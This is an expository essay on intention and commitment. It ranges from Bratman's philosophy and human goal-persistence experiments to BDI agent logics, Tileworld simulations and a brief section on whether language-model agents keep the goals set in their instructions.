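In Bratman's account, planners often decide on a later step before an earlier one. To look for this, Cheng and colleagues had 20 students play a game like Pac-Man in which the screen always shows two dots to eat. When the player reaches one dot, it vanishes and a new one appears elsewhere, while the other stays in place. A player who plans ahead may already have decided to go for the remaining dot before she sees the new one.

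When the two dots were equally far away, players chose the old dot about 60 per cent of the time. They also set off towards it sooner, after 353 milliseconds on average, compared with 405 for the new dot. Players usually switched to the new dot when the old one was five steps further away, choosing the old dot only 17 per cent of the time. They chose the new dot even less often, 4 per cent of the time, when it was five steps further away than the old one.

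One can express this bias in steps. If *D* is the number of steps by which the new dot is further away, the curve that the researchers fitted is

*log-odds of choosing the old dot = 0.47 + 0.56 × D*

The log-odds are zero, meaning an even chance, when *D* is −0.47/0.56, or about −0.84. The preference for the old dot therefore offset a little less than one extra step. Most players in the restaurant game gave up two steps, which suggests that people hold more firmly to a goal they are already pursuing than to one they have in mind for later.

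Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *The development of commitment*, gave a shorter version of the dot game to 25 five-year-olds and 25 six-year-olds in Hangzhou. When both dots were equally far away, the six-year-olds chose the old dot 58 per cent of the time, much as adults do. The five-year-olds chose it only 42 per cent of the time, favouring the new one.

Nearly all the children also took a test of attention. They pressed one key if a picture of a cat followed a picture of a dog, and another key for any other pair. Children who used the first picture to prepare for the second chose old dots more often. The correlation was 0.40, or 0.32 after allowing for age. Zhai and colleagues conclude that keeping to a plan depends on the ability to direct one's attention in advance. A correlation among 49 children can't establish this, though it makes sense that a child needs some control over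 her attention to ignore a dot that has just appeared.

### Playing in company

In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues repeated the restaurant game in four settings, with 50 new players in each. In the first, players were alone. In the second, they saw another figure on the grid and believed that a participant in a different room was controlling it, but a program that ignored them was controlling it. In the third, they played with a real person. In the fourth, they played alone while an assistant sat behind them reading a book. The researchers told everyone who shared a grid that both figures could go to the same restaurant and that neither player could affect the other's reward.

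| Setting | Kept to the first restaurant after the rigged drift | Average extra steps in that round | Average extra steps in the first nine rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 56% | 1.24 | 0.51 |
| Beside a program they took for a person | 88% | 1.88 | 1.67 |
| Beside a person | 92% | 2.48 | 1.00 |
| Alone, with someone reading in the room | 86% | 1.88 | 0.53 |

The effect of company on keeping to the first restaurant was 0.36 for the program, 0.41 for the second player and 0.33 for the reader, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Players who shared a grid also tended to avoid the other figure's restaurant. The two figures ended up in different places in 70 per cent of rounds with the program and 66 per cent with a person. But in the 29 rounds where a player showed her direction before the program did, they did so only 55 per cent of the time, which is not significantly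 different from chance. In those rounds, the player seems to have treated the restaurant as hers because she had headed for it first. Early results from children aged five to seven follow the same pattern (Cheng, Main and colleagues, *Spontaneous social coordination through visually grounded theory-of-mind in children's and adults' decision-making*).

Cheng and colleagues offer a social explanation for these findings. People who keep to their goals are predictable, which makes them good partners. The researchers suggest that people learn to value this predictability in joint activities, then hold themselves to the same standard when alone. The tendency to keep to a goal is stronger when someone else is nearby, as if it were unacceptable to drop a goal after showing it to them.

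The setting with a reader is the best evidence for this, because the reader neither played nor watched the screen. Nerves probably don't explain the result, since these players were as efficient as the solitary ones in the first nine rounds. The size of the effect is less certain. The four settings were separate experiments, and the solitary players kept to their first restaurant less often than in the original study, where the rate was 70 per cent and the procedure was nearly the same. If 70 per cent is closer to the true rate for people who play alone, the effect of the reader's presence falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

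### Effort, habit, past investment and consistency

A belief-desire theorist can explain in several ways why people keep to their first goal. The most obvious explanation is that switching takes effort. A player who has worked out a route to one restaurant would have to work out another, and she may prefer to walk two extra steps. The theorist can subtract a penalty *c* from the value of switching, so that the player switches only if she saves more than *c* steps. If *c* is above 2 for most people, the model gives the right result for the rigged drift.

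Cheng and colleagues accept that effort probably plays a part, but they doubt that it is the whole explanation, because planning a route across an empty grid takes little effort. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Chu and Schulz, who showed adults and young children cartoons of two good deeds, such as helping a hungry kitten or a lost one. Participants tended to stick with the deed they had chosen even after it became more demanding than the other, although they had no route to plan.

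Zhai and colleagues argue that the effort of switching can't explain the results of the dot game, since the new dot appears before the player has moved towards the old one. That timing rules out the effort of turning the figure round, but not the effort of planning a new route, because the player may already have planned one to the old dot.

Players' choices at the crossroads are harder to explain by effort, since neither path requires a change of route. Players avoided the closed path at the very start, when most of the planning still lay ahead. If they took that path because keeping two restaurants in mind is tiring, they should have liked it best at that point.

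Habit is a more serious alternative explanation for how players responded to the rigged drift. About nine in ten of the random drifts left the first restaurant nearer than the other, so a player who ignored drifts was usually still heading for the nearer one. By the tenth round she may have stopped checking. If so, the belief-desire theorist can explain her choice without adding another desire, because she wanted the nearer restaurant and falsely believed she was heading for it. Showing both distances on the screen would test this. But the explanation does little to undermine Bratman's view, since he holds that people keep their intentions largely through habits of not reconsidering them after minor news.

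The sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue something because they have already put effort into it, does not explain well why players kept to a goal in these games. Until a player first showed her direction, every step had brought her equally close to both restaurants, and the rigged drift then undid the one move that favoured her choice. In the dot game, she had not yet started moving toward the old dot.

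The remaining possibility is a desire to be consistent, or to look consistent to others. It fits the results with another person present particularly well, since wanting a good reputation is an ordinary desire. But its strength would have to vary a great deal. It would be worth about 0.8 of a step for the next dot and more than two steps for a restaurant, would grow when someone else is reading a book in the same room, and would be absent at a crossroads on the first square. If the theorist sets each of these values after seeing the result, the account could fit any amount of persistence, so it doesn't explain the amount observed. The theorist would need to measure the desire independently, for instance by how much the same people will pay to avoid changing their minds in unrelated choices.

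Even then, players can only want to be consistent with a decision if they have made one. The theorist could say that they want to be consistent with their own *moves*, which avoids the problem in the restaurant game. But in the dot game, they have made no moves towards the old dot.

### Commitment as a change of reward

The same group has tried writing commitment into a reward function. In the model of Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, the figure starts as an ordinary Markov decision process whose reward is the average of the rewards for the two restaurants. As it moves, it also calculates what an observer would infer from its path about where it is going. Once the observer's probabilities for the two restaurants differ by more than 0.08, the figure picks one of them at random, weighted by those probabilities. From then on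 its reward is

*r = r(chosen restaurant) + α × r(declaration)*

The declaration reward is high for squares that show an observer where the figure is heading. Entering a square earns 0.5 if figures bound for either restaurant would be equally likely to enter it next, and 1 if only a figure bound for the chosen restaurant would enter it. The researchers set the weight on this reward, α, at 5.5, so the difference between two such squares is worth 2.75, compared with 10 for reaching the restaurant. This is why the figure prefers the closed path once it has committed.

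The model's choices at the crossroads correlated at 0.98 with those of the human players, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had adjusted two numbers, the threshold and α, to fit results at only five distances. Two other results are stronger evidence for the model. With the same two numbers, it returned to its first restaurant after 90 per cent of rigged drifts. Sixty new participants then watched recorded paths and guessed the destination of each. About halfway along, they gave the true destination a probability of 0.73 for human paths and 0.75 for the model's, but only 0.66 for those of a program that treated both restaurants as desirable throughout.

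When the figure crosses the threshold, it stops valuing the second restaurant, though that restaurant is as good as before and no earlier desire led it to stop. A belief-desire theorist might still welcome the model, since the figure maximises a reward at every moment, and could call the new reward a desire. But the model also needs an event that replaces one set of desires with another, and settling a question in this way is much of what Bratman meant by forming an intention.

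### From intending to acting

Researchers infer intentions from moves in the games, but health psychologists usually ask people what they intend. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich and colleagues, 2015) explains that people typically rate their agreement with statements such as "I intend to do X" in a questionnaire, and researchers later record what they did. Paschal Sheeran pooled earlier reviews of such studies in 2002 and found a correlation of 0.53 between stated intentions and behaviour, which means that intentions account for about 28 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

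A correlation between intentions and behaviour doesn't show that intentions cause behaviour, since people who intend to exercise may already be in the habit of it. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Sheeran therefore reviewed 47 experiments that strengthened one group's intentions and compared its behaviour with a control group's. On average, the two groups' intentions differed by 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people vary), but their behaviour differed by only 0.36.

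Changing people's intentions seems to change their behavior, though behavior changes much less than intentions do. This is a problem for the view that people normally do what they have settled on doing. The finding helps little in deciding whether intentions are separate from desires, because a leaflet that persuades people to intend to exercise probably also makes them want to exercise or convinces them that it works.

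Experiments on *implementation intentions* come closer. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer gave this name to plans of the form "If situation Y arises, I will do X." Mara, who intends to go to the lake, would form one by telling herself, "If the 9.15 comes in, I will board it." Researchers can take people with the same goal and randomly assign some of them to make such a plan. The two groups should then want the goal equally, on average, so a difference in behaviour must come from the planning.

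*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, a 2006 review by Gollwitzer and Sheeran, combined 94 tests of whether planning helps people reach their goals and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. Researchers have now combined 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. The plans worked better when people put them in if-then form, rehearsed them and were highly motivated to reach the goal.

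These results support Bratman's claim that plans do something that wanting the goal does not, but they don't show that a plan is more than desires and beliefs. On Sinhababu's account, a person who intends something believes that a certain situation will arise and that acting in a certain way then would help achieve the goal. An if-then plan may supply this belief or bring it to mind at the right moment. On this account, plans should also work better in people who want the goal more, because the desire motivates the action.

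### Attention and the brain

If commitment is partly a matter of attention, as the work with children suggests, researchers may be able to find it in the brain. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) had people work towards a goal bit by bit and decide repeatedly whether to continue or give up their progress for a better goal. They scanned the brains of 30 people during the task and also tested 26 patients with brain lesions. (Eleanor Holton, who led the study, is not Richard Holton, the philosopher who wrote on resolutions.)

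People tended to stay with a goal for too long. Those who did so most also focused more on things connected with it, and while pursuing one goal they became less sensitive to the value of the alternatives. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, predicted both tendencies. Patients with damage to this region gave up goals more readily and performed better as a result.

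The patients' results are the most important, because damage that reduces commitment suggests that the region helps to produce it, whereas a scan can show only that activity there accompanies commitment. The patients also performed better, which shows that commitment can hurt performance when alternatives are easy to compare. In this respect the task is like the grid games and unlike writing a book or arranging to meet a friend.

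The finding seems to support Bratman's claim that an intention keeps other options out of consideration, but a desire theorist can accept it too. Hume and Sinhababu both hold that desires direct attention to their objects, and a desire that had grown stronger as its goal came nearer might have the same effect. Knowing which brain region is involved doesn't settle the matter either, because *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, a review of research on goal-directed behaviour, connects it with comparing the value of options as well as with commitment. An explanation based on sunk costs is also more plausible here than on the grid, because these people had made real progress they would lose by switching.

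### Asking the player to choose again

An experimenter could separate commitment from a cost of switching because they should affect a choice at different points. A cost of switching, or a desire to be consistent, affects a player's choice whenever she compares the two restaurants, while a commitment of Bratman's kind mainly keeps her from comparing them.

Suppose, then, that players choose a restaurant and take a few steps towards it, before a drift leaves the figure equally far from both. The screen shows the distances and a route to each restaurant throughout, so nobody has to plan a new route or misjudges which is nearer. In half the rounds, picked at random, the game simply pauses for three seconds. In the other half it pauses for as long and asks the player which restaurant she wants to go to now. With invented figures, the accounts predict roughly the following:

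| Explanation | Keeps to the first restaurant after a pause | Keeps to it after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Neither commitment nor a cost of switching | 50% | 50% |
| A cost of switching, or a desire to be consistent | 75% | 75% |
| A commitment that keeps the question closed | 75% | About 50% |

The question itself might remind a player of her first choice or hint that she ought to change it. To measure these effects, the experimenter could add rounds in which the computer steers the figure part of the way to one restaurant and the player has made no choice. Real results would probably fall between the last two rows, and Bratman's later appeal to self-government gives us reason to expect some preference for the first restaurant even after the question.

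A desire theorist could also explain a large drop by saying that, before the question, the player's desire to eat had combined with her belief about only one of the routes. As with the driver and her two roads, that answer concedes most of what Bratman claims. The theorist could not attribute the drop to the time or effort of switching, because switching would still take that time or effort after the question.

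## How artificial agents choose and keep goals

Experimenters have to infer from a person's moves whether that person has stopped reconsidering a goal, but the builder of an artificial agent can decide this by writing the rule for when the agent drops a goal. Since the 1980s, researchers have compared two agent designs that roughly match the two accounts.

The design closer to the belief-desire model is the Markov decision process, which puts all of an agent's aims on one scale of reward. Simari and Parsons explain in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (2006) that such an agent usually computes a *policy* beforehand, listing the best action for every state it could be in. At each step it then looks up the action for its present state instead of working out the best one afresh.

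The rival design, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, comes from Bratman's work. It first deliberates about what to achieve, then picks a plan, often from a library of ready-made ones. It follows this plan until it finds that the plan won't work, or that the goal can't be achieved or is no longer the best one. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) reports that the Procedural Reasoning System, an early BDI program, was first used to detect faults on the Space Shuttle.

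### Conditions for dropping a goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, described an agent's commitment by stating when it can drop its goals. Their central notion is a *persistent goal*. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly different version of the definition, in which an agent has a persistent goal *p*, relative to a reason *q*, if:

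1. It believes that *p* is now false.
2. It has the goal that *p* be true at some time.
3. It keeps this goal at least until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that *q* is false.

In symbols, where ◇ means "at some time from now on" and □ means "always from now on":

*PGOAL(p, q) = BEL(¬p) ∧ GOAL(◇p) ∧ UNTIL[ BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p) ∨ BEL(¬q), GOAL(◇p) ]*

Suppose that *p* is Mara's spending Saturday at the lake and *q* is her sister's being free to join her. Mara believes that she has not yet had her day at the lake (the first clause), and the day is one of her goals (the second). A goal is narrower than a desire here, because an agent's goals must be consistent with each other and with its beliefs. Mara can want both to work on Saturday and to go to the lake, but she can't have both as goals. She keeps the goal until she has had her day, thinks she never will, or learns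 that her sister can't come (the third clause), so a better offer alone is not enough for her to drop it.

On this theory, an agent intends an *action* if it has a persistent goal of having done the action while believing throughout that it was doing so. Suppose Mara intends to travel to the lake. If she falls asleep on what she thinks is the train to work and wakes up at the lake, she has not done what she intended.

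Cohen and Levesque build intentions out of beliefs and goals rather than treating intending as a separate state. A goal counts as an intention because of how long it lasts, not how strong it is. Because the third clause is about the future, the definition oddly rules out a real commitment that is later abandoned for something better. If Mara drops the lake on Saturday for a better offer, she had no persistent goal on Friday, however determined she was.

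Creel reports several objections by Munindar Singh. One is that an agent cannot intend the same action twice in a row, because having a persistent goal requires believing that its object is currently false, and the agent has just done the action. Singh also argued that a theorem about when persistent goals come about implies that they do so even if the agent does nothing to achieve them. Creel tried to repair the theory by adding a condition about what the agent expects. Engineers had still found the original version useful and applied it to industrial robots and teams of software agents.

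### The pain of a filling

A patient can intend to have a tooth filled, and believe that it will hurt, without intending the pain. This distinction is hard to capture in a logic. In Cohen and Levesque's theory, the futures an agent aims at must be among those it believes possible. If the patient believes that every filling hurts, she is in pain in all the futures she aims at, so the pain is one of her goals under the theory.

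Under the definition of a persistent goal, a patient who expects a filling to hurt need not be committed to the pain. Suppose that the dentist mentions a new anaesthetic and she stops believing that the filling will hurt. The pain is then no longer among her goals, although she doesn't think that she has already suffered it or that she never could. The third clause of the definition lets an agent drop a persistent goal only if she believes one of those two things, so the pain was never a persistent goal.

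This answer works only if the patient can change her mind about whether fillings hurt. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, require that an agent be able to intend a filling without intending the pain, even if it will always believe that fillings hurt. They treat intention as a basic state alongside belief and goal, and give each state its own set of possible worlds. An agent has something as a goal only if it holds in all the agent's goal worlds, and some of these may differ from every world the agent believes possible. Pain is therefore not a goal if the filling is painless in at least one goal world.

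Rao and Georgeff's logic allows a patient to intend a filling without intending the pain, but it doesn't explain why the patient wouldn't intend the pain, since its rules would equally allow that. Beddor and Goldstein's idea that the patient is deciding about the filling and not about the pain explains more. Rao and Georgeff also acknowledge an unwanted consequence of their logic, which is that its agents intend every logical truth, for instance that it will either rain tomorrow or not.

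### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Making intention a basic state lets Rao and Georgeff define different kinds of commitment by when an agent may give up an intention:

- A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has achieved it.
- A *single-minded* agent keeps it until it believes that it has achieved it or no longer believes that it can.
- An *open-minded* agent keeps it until it believes that it has achieved it or no longer has it as a goal.

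Suppose three artificial agents, one of each kind, are in Mara's position and intend to get to the lake on Saturday. At eight that morning, the client doubles the fee for finishing the translation that day, so an agent choosing its goals afresh would choose to work. At nine, a flood closes the railway and every road to the lake.

| Agent | After the new fee | After the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Still intends to go | Still intends to go |
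| Single-minded | Still intends to go | Free to give up and work |
| Open-minded | Free to give up and work | Already at work, if it gave up at eight |

In Rao and Georgeff's system, an agent believes that whatever it intends is possible, so the blind agent can keep its intention only if it never comes to believe that the flood has cut off the lake. They also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. Since a blind agent can give up an intention only by believing that it has achieved it, they can prove that it will eventually believe this. They admit that the proof works whether or not the agent acts on its intentions, which makes it less useful. They therefore prove a further result about single-minded agents that perform only intended actions and don't forget what they believed about the results.

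An agent can also mix these strategies. Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. It would give up going to the lake if its goals changed, but once it had chosen the train, it would not start comparing the train with the car.

None of these strategies quite matches Bratman's account, in which an agent habitually ignores small changes and responds to large ones. If the forecast gets slightly worse, the open-minded agent keeps its intention as long as the lake remains a goal. But whether it remains one may depend on whether the agent reexamines its goals, and the definitions do not specify when it should. Rao and Georgeff present their three types only as a foundation for studying reconsideration.

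### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

Researchers have studied when an agent should reconsider its plan in the Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent earns points by filling holes with tiles. Holes appear and disappear while the agent thinks or moves. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version without tiles, in which the agent scores by reaching a hole. Simari and Parsons describe the settings in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*. A *bold* agent finishes its current plan before making another, while a *cautious* agent reconsiders after every action. *Dynamism* is the number of steps the world takes for each step the agent takes, and *planning cost* is the number of steps the agent spends making a plan.

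Suppose a hole is five squares away, planning takes two steps, and the cautious agent makes a new plan before each move. The bold agent plans only once and arrives after 2 + 5 = 7 steps, while the cautious one arrives after 5 × (2 + 1) = 15. If the hole lasts ten steps, only the bold agent scores. But if the hole vanishes after three steps, the bold agent walks on to an empty square, while the cautious agent can turn to another hole.

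Kinny and Georgeff found that an agent's score depended on how often it reconsidered, how fast the world changed, how much it could see and how reliably its actions worked. Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated their work in a more complex Tileworld. Her agents also had to refuel and stockpile tiles, and they scored more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. They had more to think about, so careful deliberation was more likely to improve their scores. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination.

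The most committed agent rarely reconsidered a plan before finishing it, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it noticed. The table gives the *t*-statistic for the difference between their average scores, which measures how clearly the difference stands out from chance variation, not its size.

| Rate of change | *t*-statistic for the advantage of commitment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
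| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 7.0 |
| 40 | 3.2 |
| 60 | 0.7 |

The most committed agent did better on average at every rate, but the advantage was not very large, and it was not statistically significant at the lowest and highest rates. Past a certain point, more commitment did not improve performance.

The advantage also grew and then shrank as the world sped up. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them, so ignoring them helps little. As the world speeds up, the agent loses more by stopping to think, but it also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so missing a good one does more harm. In the fastest world, both agents scored very poorly.

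These results support Bratman's argument from limited resources, especially for agents with many distractions and little time to think about them, since commitment helped these agents most. Pollack had worked with Bratman on the theory behind the strategy, and the Tileworld is designed so that thinking uses up time. The experiments therefore assumed that thinking takes time, but they did test whether commitment saves enough time to make up for the opportunities it misses. At the rates of change she tested, the missed opportunities did not outweigh the time saved.

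A belief-desire theorist can accept all this. An agent that maximises reward should think less when thinking lowers its reward. Simari and Parsons mention earlier work that used a Markov decision process to decide when a BDI agent should reconsider its intentions. A calculation of reward then determines how firmly the agent keeps its commitments. That fits Bratman's suggestion that a designer can choose whatever policy works best.

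### Too many states to list

Simari and Parsons also compared BDI agents with Markov agents in the simplified Tileworld. A Markov agent needs an action for every state, and a state consists of the agent's position together with the arrangement of holes. On a grid of *n* by *n* squares, the agent has *n*² possible positions. Each square may or may not contain a hole, so the number of states is

*n² × 2^(n²)*

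A 3-by-3 grid has 4,608 states, a 4-by-4 grid has just over a million, and a 7-by-7 grid has about 10¹⁶. Simari and Parsons could compute a complete policy only for grids of about 4 by 4, so they used approximations on larger grids. Some of the approximate agents tracked only the nearest one, two or three holes. Another combined the solutions for four overlapping 4-by-4 grids into a 7-by-7 window that moved with the agent.

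On the 7-by-7 grid, the best approximation, which tracked three holes, outscored the BDI agent even when planning took the BDI agent no time. On a 20-by-20 grid, the BDI agent did far better when the world changed slowly and never worse when it changed faster, although planning now took it two steps each time. Simari and Parsons ran each model 20 times at each rate of change and called their conclusions tentative.

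On the large grid, the BDI agent could see every hole, while the Markov agent with the moving window could see only three squares in each direction, so the reversal does not show that keeping a goal is better than maximising reward. The BDI agent could handle that much information because it planned a route to one hole and did not work out what to do in the many states it would never reach. This supports Bratman's claim that partial plans suit agents with limited resources. It is weaker evidence for the value of *sticking* to a plan, because an agent could plan for one hole at a time and still change its mind after every step.

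### Translating plans into policies

In their later paper, Simari and Parsons showed how to translate between the two designs. To get a plan from a policy, their method follows the policy from the agent's present state, assuming each action has its most likely result, until it reaches a state that is better than its neighbours. That state becomes the agent's intention, and the actions that led to it become its plan.

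The reverse translation turns the plan into a series of rewards. If Mara's plan has three steps (walk to the station, board the train, get off at the lake) and achieving the goal is worth 7, the steps receive values of 1 × 7 = 7, 2 × 7 = 14 and 3 × 7 = 21. An agent that follows the increasing values carries out the plan. The standard method for solving Markov decision processes then spreads these values to the surrounding states, so that an agent that strays from the plan can return to it.

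Simari and Parsons prove that the plans of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent agree with the best policy if the agent always picks the best intention and the best plan for it, and breaks ties as the policy does. The result extends to worlds where actions can fail, if the agent accounts for the risk of failure when choosing intentions and plans. It also extends to agents that are unsure which state they are in, if each state is replaced by a set of probabilities over the possible states.

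These conditions are hard to meet because a BDI agent normally chooses its goal before working out how to reach it, so it doesn't know what reaching it will require or how likely it is to succeed. Simari and Parsons give this as the reason such agents struggle to act optimally. The policy they derive from a set of plans also reflects the agent's intention at only one moment, and may no longer fit if that intention changes. They can get a complete policy by having the BDI agent deliberate in every possible state and recording what it would do, but this takes at least as much computation as solving the Markov problem directly.

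The complete translation does not show that intentions are merely a pattern of choices that maximise reward, because it has the agent deliberate afresh in every state, and an agent committed to an earlier choice does not do this. The two drivers, for example, differ only in which route they have settled on. A policy gives one action for each state, so if the state includes only the junction and the traffic, both drivers must do the same thing. The policy can reproduce their different behaviour only if we add "has settled on Route 101" to the description of the state, which makes the intention part of the state. The human navigation experiments raise the same issue, because players in the same square went to different restaurants depending on where they had first headed.

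A BDI program stores its intentions separately from its beliefs and desires, so a programmer can change an intention and leave everything else alone, which is hard to do with people. For example, the programmer could replace "take Route 101" with "take Route 280" and watch where the agent turns. One belief may also have to change, since in Rao and Georgeff's logic an agent believes that it has whatever intentions it has. The experiment would show that intentions are separate states in an agent with this design. Sinhababu could accept this result, since his account covers only human beings.

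### Reading intentions off choices

Often nobody can inspect or edit an agent's intentions and has to judge them by what the agent does. In 2023 Filip Cano Córdoba and colleagues proposed a measure for this purpose, the *intention quotient*, and applied it to collisions caused by autonomous vehicles. It compares the agent's actual policy with the policies that would make an event most and least likely:

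*intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)*

Here *P* is the probability of the event under the agent's own policy, and the other two terms are the highest and lowest probabilities the agent could have brought about by its choice of policy. If Mara could make her chance of a day at the lake anything from 0 to 0.9, and leaves early enough to make it 0.9, her quotient is 1. If she dawdles and cuts the chance to 0.63, her quotient is 0.63/0.9 = 0.7. A high quotient is good evidence of intention only if the agent could have made a large difference to the event's probability.

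In the case of the dentist's patient, the quotient alone does not distinguish the filling she wants from the pain that comes with it. She could have avoided both by staying at home, and going makes both certain, so her quotient is 1 for each. Telling them apart requires changing the situation, for example by offering an anaesthetic. If she accepts it, her quotient for the filling stays at 1 while her quotient for the pain drops. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also examine alternative scenarios for a similar reason, since one course of events may not be enough to establish an agent's aim.

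The quotient can measure commitment only if one follows it over time. Under the good forecast, a Markov agent with Mara's desires and a BDI agent that has settled on the lake would both score 1 for going there. When the forecast gets slightly worse, the Markov agent stays home to work and its quotient falls to 0, while the BDI agent still scores 1. This shows that the BDI agent persists, but either a stored intention or a large enough penalty for switching would produce the same result.

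### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent is a program in which a model trained to predict text chooses the actions, often after writing out a plan. Unlike a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, the model isn't programmed with a list of intentions or a rule for dropping them, so it is harder to say whether it has any.

One argument that such agents have beliefs and desires uses a lenient standard that the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed long before they existed. Creel quotes his view that it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs or wants to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it does about a person. Suppose an agent has to get someone to the lake, looks up buses, and switches to trains when it learns that the buses aren't running. Saying that it wants to get the person there and believes the buses are off helps predict what it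 will do next, as it would with a human assistant. Creel regards this way of talking as merely a tool for understanding complex systems, which leaves open whether anything inside the machine corresponds to the want.

It is hard to tell from a model's internal activity what guides its actions. Researchers can train a second program, called a probe, to detect from this activity whether the model is processing a true sentence or a false one. But the probe may have learned something that only correlates with truth, such as how often people assert the sentence, and the model may not use that information when it acts. Similarly, an agent may write a plan that has no influence on its actions. Researchers can test this by changing the written plan but not the task and seeing whether the actions change to match, much as Smith asks whether the pianist would have played a different note if he had wanted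 something else.

In 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues tested whether language-model agents keep to a goal stated in their instructions when they are later exposed to competing goals. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest test, but every model drifted to some extent. Newer models have since replaced these, so the figure is a poor guide to present systems. A more lasting finding is that the drift was associated with a tendency to continue patterns in the text as the text grew longer. An agent with this tendency might also keep a goal simply because the record shows it pursuing that goal, so persistence alone is weak evidence of commitment.

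Failing to keep a plan is ambiguous too. On Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent that drops a goal for no listed reason never had a persistent goal. That is too strict for intentions in general, since people often form real intentions and give them up too easily. A better test is how the plan affected the agent's actions before the agent dropped it. If an agent booked a train, turned down an outing that clashed with the trip and then switched to another task for no reason, the plan guided its actions for a while, which suggests a fragile intention. If the agent would have acted the same way without the plan, it probably had no such intention. If it gave up because a flood had closed the line, it did nothing wrong.

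Promises to others require more than persistence. Levesque and colleagues imagine two drivers in convoy, one of whom leads until the other knows the way home. If each merely intends to do his part, a leader who realises that he is lost can drop the goal and drive off without telling the other. Under their definition of a joint commitment, a driver who privately discovers that the goal is impossible, or that they have already achieved it, must still make this known to the other. By this standard, a language-model agent that promises a colleague a report and then finds that the data do not exist is right to stop writing, but it breaks its commitment if it moves on without telling the colleague.
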